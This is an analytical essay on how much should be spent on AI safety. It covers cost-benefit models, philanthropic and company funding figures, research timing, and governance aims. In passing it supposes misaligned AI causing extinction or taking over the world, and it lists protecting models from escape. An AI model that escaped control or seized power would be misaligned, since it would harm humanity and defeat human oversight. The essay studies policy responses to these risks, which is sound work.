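Companies pay for some safety because customers want models that follow instructions and don't delete their files. They have much less financial reason to guard against a failure so severe that no customers would survive it. Competition makes this problem worse. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that industry insiders think the race for AI supremacy and the push for safety may be impossible to reconcile.

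A government can tax people to pay for public goods, but it answers only to its own citizens. A US government that counts only American lives ignores 96% of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs \$1 trillion and lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. By their most cautious calculation, the measure is worth \$646 billion to the United States, so the country would refuse to pay for it alone, even though a group of countries that shared the cost could all gain.

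The Future of Humanity Institute's 2014 brief called protection from catastrophe an "intergenerational public good" because future people can neither pay nor vote. The brief adds that regulation imposes its costs on a few companies, which lobby against it, while its benefits are spread across many people and go unnoticed when it works. Protection against unprecedented dangers is even harder to fund, because paying for a public good requires agreement and the few people who take such dangers seriously have to persuade everyone else. In an ordinary market, those few could move prices by betting on the danger.

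### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley ask what the US government should spend if it ignores people abroad and applies the rules it already uses for road safety. They propose a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than \$400 billion over ten years. They judge that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

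At \$7 million each, those lives are worth \$1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to \$646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

AI safety and governance account for at most \$10 billion of the package, and most of the rest would go to defenses against pandemics, so the total doesn't show that the AI part is worthwhile. But on the same cautious assumptions, spending \$10 billion on AI safety and governance would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

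Shulman and Thornley avoid relying on the value of future generations. They think that argument would justify excessive sacrifices, such as cutting Social Security and medical care to pay for minuscule reductions in risk, and that voters would reject it. They expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as policy based on that argument would. It would mainly leave out projects, such as refuges, that could help humanity recover from a catastrophe but would do little for most people now alive.

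In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) arrives at far larger sums. If a life is worth \$10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth \$100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US output per person. Spread over twenty years, that is about 6% of output a year. This figure is a ceiling because it applies only if the money would remove the whole risk. Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of around 0.3%, though he sees little reason to think that amount was ideal.

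Jones's model also accounts for how effectively spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, AI poses a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's output would eliminate a quarter of it. Even with no weight given to future generations, optimal spending is 15.8% of output every year for ten years. Jones also ran ten million simulations with varied inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output, and it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

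However, the baseline recommendation costs almost four times as much as it is worth. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income per person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values the life people would have left after the decade at about 120 years of consumption, so the reduction in risk is worth about 0.4 years. The model seems to have mixed units, with spending measured in ten-year periods and the value of life in single years.

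With years used throughout, the model's optimal spending is zero in the baseline case. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and the optimal amount is 8.3% of output a year for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk. The median risk that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Jones's case for very heavy spending therefore holds for people who share those estimates, but not for people who put the risk at 1%.

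Even at 1%, the recommendation to spend nothing depends on a pessimistic assumption about how much spending lowers the risk. In the model, the first billion dollars lowers it by only about one in eight million. Research that lowered it two and a half times as much would be worth funding, and Shulman and Thornley's package would have to do much better than that to meet their estimate.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner ask how much a planner acting for all humanity would pay to avoid extinction by a misaligned AI. They find that the planner would pay a great deal even if extinction were unlikely, and might refuse to build the AI if some of the risk were unavoidable. The planner would refuse only if there were a limit to how much good extra wealth can do. Without that limit, immense wealth could outweigh the danger, but the planner would still pay heavily to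 reduce it.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is investing alarmingly little in AI safety. Their willingness-to-pay calculation supports large spending only if money can buy a large reduction in risk. A planner might be willing to pay a tenth of the world's income to eliminate a danger but have no useful way to spend the money.

### What the world spends now

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of philanthropic funders, lists about \$0.55 billion in donations for 2025 and about \$1.8 billion expected for 2026. The totals count some grants twice and leave out spending by companies and governments. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed \$168 million in 2024 and \$351 million in 2025, and is on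 track for over \$1 billion in 2026.

One percent of US output is roughly \$290 billion, about 160 times the philanthropic total for AI safety. Ferguson's upper estimate of the AI industry's spending is \$9 trillion over five years, or \$1.8 trillion a year. By that estimate, philanthropists spend about a tenth of a cent on safety for every dollar the industry might spend on AI.

Companies' own safety work is harder to count. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for a single week. Other companies may devote a different share, and the figure depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers track how they allocate computing power, which would make comparisons between companies possible.

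The field is also much less neglected than it was. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about \$40 million for 2019, so philanthropic spending has grown roughly 45-fold in seven years. Arguments that relied on almost nobody working on the problem need updating.

Money may no longer be the main constraint on AI safety work, because another billion dollars would do little if grantmakers had no time to spend it well. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff at Coefficient Giving write that many important gaps have attracted no good applications. They now try to design projects and recruit people to run them, which takes far more staff time per dollar than choosing among applicants.

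Chuzeville (2026) estimates in *AI safety philanthropic capital* that the AI safety field could responsibly use only about \$0.92 billion in 2028. Funders already expect to give about twice that in 2026, so either the estimate is too low, it covers a narrower range of work, or some of the 2026 money will be poorly spent.

Safety funding could also fall suddenly, because many donors' fortunes depend on AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely those companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted replied that safety funding might then matter less, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. That is only partly reassuring, because a slowdown would be a good time to prepare, but there would be less money to do it.

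### From a billion dollars to lives saved

A rough calculation can connect spending with risk. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, suggests that when people have little idea how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort should raise the chance of solving it by about the same amount. Let $R$ be the risk of catastrophe, $f$ the fraction of it that a doubling of effort removes, and $x$ the amount the field would otherwise spend. An extra amount $\Delta x$ then lowers the risk by

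$$f\,R\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{x+\Delta x}{x}\right).$$

At the 2026 rate, philanthropists would spend about \$9 billion over five years. An extra \$1 billion is about 15% of a doubling of that spending. If the risk is 5% and a doubling removes a tenth of it, the extra money would lower the risk by 0.076 percentage points. This would save about six million lives in expectation, at about \$160 each.

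$f$ is the weakest input because nobody has measured it. The table shows results for values of $f$ that span a factor of a thousand, using the median risk estimates of both AI researchers and superforecasters.

| Share of the risk that a doubling of effort removes | Cost per life if the risk is 5% | Cost per life if the risk is 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | \$160 | \$2,200 |
| 1% | \$1,600 | \$22,000 |
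| 0.1% | \$16,000 | \$220,000 |
| 0.01% | \$160,000 | \$2.2 million |

The best public health program in Tarsney's comparison saves a life for about \$3,000. At the AI researchers' estimate of a 5% risk, safety work does better than that if doubling it removes more than about 0.5% of the risk, so the research could fall well short of expectations and still compare well. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, doubling it has to remove about 7% of the risk, so AI safety is roughly competitive with the best charities only on an optimistic view of the research.

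A government needs much less, because it routinely pays millions of dollars to save a life. If the US government counted only American lives, the costs in the table would be about 24 times as high. Without discounting, all but the bottom right-hand case would still fall below \$7 million.

These figures count every catastrophe as killing everyone alive, which overstates the deaths when people survive but lose control of their future. They also leave out companies' spending. If the true total were \$90 billion instead of \$9 billion, an extra billion would do about a tenth as much good. $f$ would be negative for research that increased the danger, for example by making AI more capable.

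The calculation does not support spreading the money evenly. If half the projects in a portfolio achieve nothing and a few are very good, a funder who can tell them apart may do more good than one with twice the budget who cannot. This makes the shortage of grantmakers more serious than it appears from total spending.

### Which work to do first

Some safety work is better done late, when people know more. Ord wrote in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats. A researcher who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that AI takes a different form, or that somebody else would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done at that time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

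Other work is more valuable early. Ord's examples include setting a better direction, so that people waste less effort on the wrong one, and training, so that people can use their skills for longer. He also thought an early hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to happen in sequence, so adding many more researchers later can't fully make up for a late start. Ord recommended building the field first and leaving most of the specific research for later decades.

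That advice assumed that most of the risk was decades away. Cotton-Barratt considered what to do if nobody knows the date. If AI comes early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each person's contribution matters more. He compared the value of work aimed at AI arriving "soon", within twenty years, with work aimed at its arriving "later", in the following fifty:

$$\frac{\text{value of work for soon}}{\text{value of work for later}} = \frac{p_S}{p_L}\times\frac{n_S}{n_L}\times\frac{r_L}{r_S}.$$

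Here $p$ is the probability of each case, $n$ measures how relevant today's work would be to it, and $r$ is the total work people would do before AI arrived. Median guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave $0.22 \times 1.5 \times 10 = 3.3$. By these guesses, direct work for an early arrival was about three times as valuable as direct work for a late one, even though the researchers thought an early arrival was much less likely.

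In a second model, work today attracts more work later, so the field keeps growing in proportion. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each case. The estimates gave $0.22 \times 3 = 0.66$, which slightly favored the later case. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models but had limited trust in either, because the inputs varied greatly from person to person.

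Shorter forecasts move both results toward the early case. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord gives about a one-in-five chance that AI able to take over the world if misaligned will arrive within five years. His median date is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. The table applies Cotton-Barratt's formulas to different chances of an early arrival. The last two rows count "soon" as within five years, and all rows keep Cotton-Barratt's other inputs, which nobody has updated.

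| Chance that AI comes soon | Value ratio for direct work | Value ratio if the field keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| 18% within 20 years (2015 estimates) | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 20% within 5 years (Ord) | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| 50% within 5 years | 15 | 3 |

Under both models, preparing for an early arrival is the better choice at even odds. One reader of *Broad timelines*, commenting on the EA Forum, gives about those odds for the full automation of AI research. The reader adds that work aimed at short timelines tends to remain more useful if AI takes longer than work aimed at long timelines does if AI arrives early.

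Ord agrees that governments and universities should prepare much more for the early arrival of decisive AI systems, but thinks AI safety specialists may be neglecting slower projects. For example, a book might take five years to have an effect. On his forecast, it has a one-in-five chance of coming too late, so it keeps 80% of its expected value. Someone who expects decisive systems in 2027, as the shortest forecasts suggest, should discount its value much more.

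Suppose a training program takes five years and then yields ten times as much research as its staff could have done themselves. With an 80% chance of finishing in time, its expected output is eight times that of direct work. But if AI takes that long to arrive, the field may also have done ten times as much other research by then, and on Cotton-Barratt's model each extra hour would be worth a tenth as much, which would cancel the advantage. The best case for slow projects is therefore that they supply something the field would otherwise still lack, such as experienced officials or a new line of research.

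Ord's reason for delaying specific research has also weakened since 2014. Researchers can now experiment on models that misbehave in relevant ways, so they no longer have to guess what AI will look like. Deeper uncertainty about superintelligence remains, but waiting another decade to resolve it is risky because superintelligence might arrive first.

### What governance adds to technical research

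A safety technique protects people only if developers use it. Suppose three companies each build a superintelligence that carries an independent 10% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is about 27%. If researchers find a method that cuts each system's risk to 1% and all three companies use it, the total falls to about 3%. If one company refuses because the method is slow or expensive, the total is still about 12%.

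Governance can change who uses the method, through laws, liability, inspections or agreements between countries. The Future of Humanity Institute's brief proposed requiring institutions that do dangerous research to insure themselves against catastrophic accidents, so that they bear some of the cost of the risk. This could work for a large accident, but no insurer could cover human extinction. The institute also suggested a government contact to whom scientists could report dangers anonymously. That seems easier to apply to AI, since employees often know about problems before anyone else.

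Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. A 1% levy on \$1.8 trillion of yearly AI spending would raise \$18 billion, ten times what philanthropists expect to give. The levy would address the public-good problem directly by making the companies that create the risk contribute. But it would put far more money into a field where good projects are already hard to find, so governments would need to build expertise before they could spend most of it well.

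Governance also has to settle questions that alignment leaves open. An AI that perfectly obeys its owner is aligned with its owner, who may be a tyrant. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn look for aims that people with very different values and interests could share. They group them under four headings:

- **Efficiency:** People should gain the benefits of safe superintelligence without undue delay, avoid destructive conflict on the way, and be able to stabilize the world if some technology makes that necessary.
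- **Allocation:** Everyone should share in the benefits, because everyone bears the risk. If AI creates enormous wealth, people should use a little of it to satisfy many different values that are cheap to satisfy.
- **Population:** People should avoid mistreating digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own. They should also coordinate decisions about creating new minds, which could multiply much faster than humans.
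- **Process:** Whoever makes the decisions should be responsible and wise, and able to act quickly and adapt to unfamiliar conditions.

Some of these aims conflict. A body strong enough to stabilize the world could also seize control of it, and moving quickly may leave little time to consult the people who bear the risk. The list is still useful because it shows what a narrower policy would miss. For example, a country could prevent an AI takeover and still leave most people with no share of the gains.

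In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very rapid technological change to raise problems besides misaligned AI, such as new weapons, disputes over outer space and a flood of persuasive falsehoods. They are particularly concerned that AI could help a small group take power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Automated armies and bureaucracies might remove that check.

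Digital minds pose a different problem, because people could give them too little moral consideration or too much. Treating AI systems purely as property might cause suffering on an enormous scale if they can suffer. But if they can't, giving them extensive rights could hand influence to whoever owns the most computers. For example, if each copy of a digital mind had a vote, a rich company could make enough copies to decide an election.

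An aligned superintelligence could presumably give better advice on these problems than anyone can now, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some of them will arise before such advice is available, and that early decisions may be hard to reverse. There is good reason to start work on the concentration of power early, because a group that has already seized power could choose not to seek advice on sharing it. The case for writing detailed rules about distant galaxies now is weaker, unless somebody is likely to make lasting claims to them soon.

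### Where people who disagree about speed agree

The main positions differ on when superintelligence should be developed, but they support much of the same work. The table's entries are inferred from each position's reasoning, so individual supporters may disagree with them.

| Kind of work | Safety before speed | Changing the order | Faster growth | Superintelligence soon | Halting AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
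| Alignment research | Yes | Yes, if it adds little to capabilities | Yes | Yes, it allows an earlier launch | Yes, as a condition for resuming |
| Testing and outside audits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, to decide when to launch | Yes, but they can't replace a halt |
| Protecting models from theft and escape | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defenses against pandemics and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, a central aim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
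| Preventing extreme concentration of power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including by those who enforce the halt |
| Ways to verify a pause | Yes | Yes | For short pauses | For a short pause before launch | Yes, essential |
| Slowing AI now | If the time makes AI safer | If it lets defenses come first | Usually no | Usually no | Yes |
| Speeding up AI now | No | Usually no | Often | Often | No |

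Support for work on verifying a pause extends beyond people who want a halt. Someone who favors Bostrom's short pause before launch also needs a way to check that rivals have paused.

More safety research need not delay AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capabilities research. If the extra computing power for safety comes from the customers' share, AI advances on the same schedule. In the main scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts lower. Also cutting capabilities research improves the result by less than one percentage point under the rules Gan tested. Any company willing to serve its customers a little less could make this change, though the size of the benefit depends on the return to safety research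 that Gan assumes.
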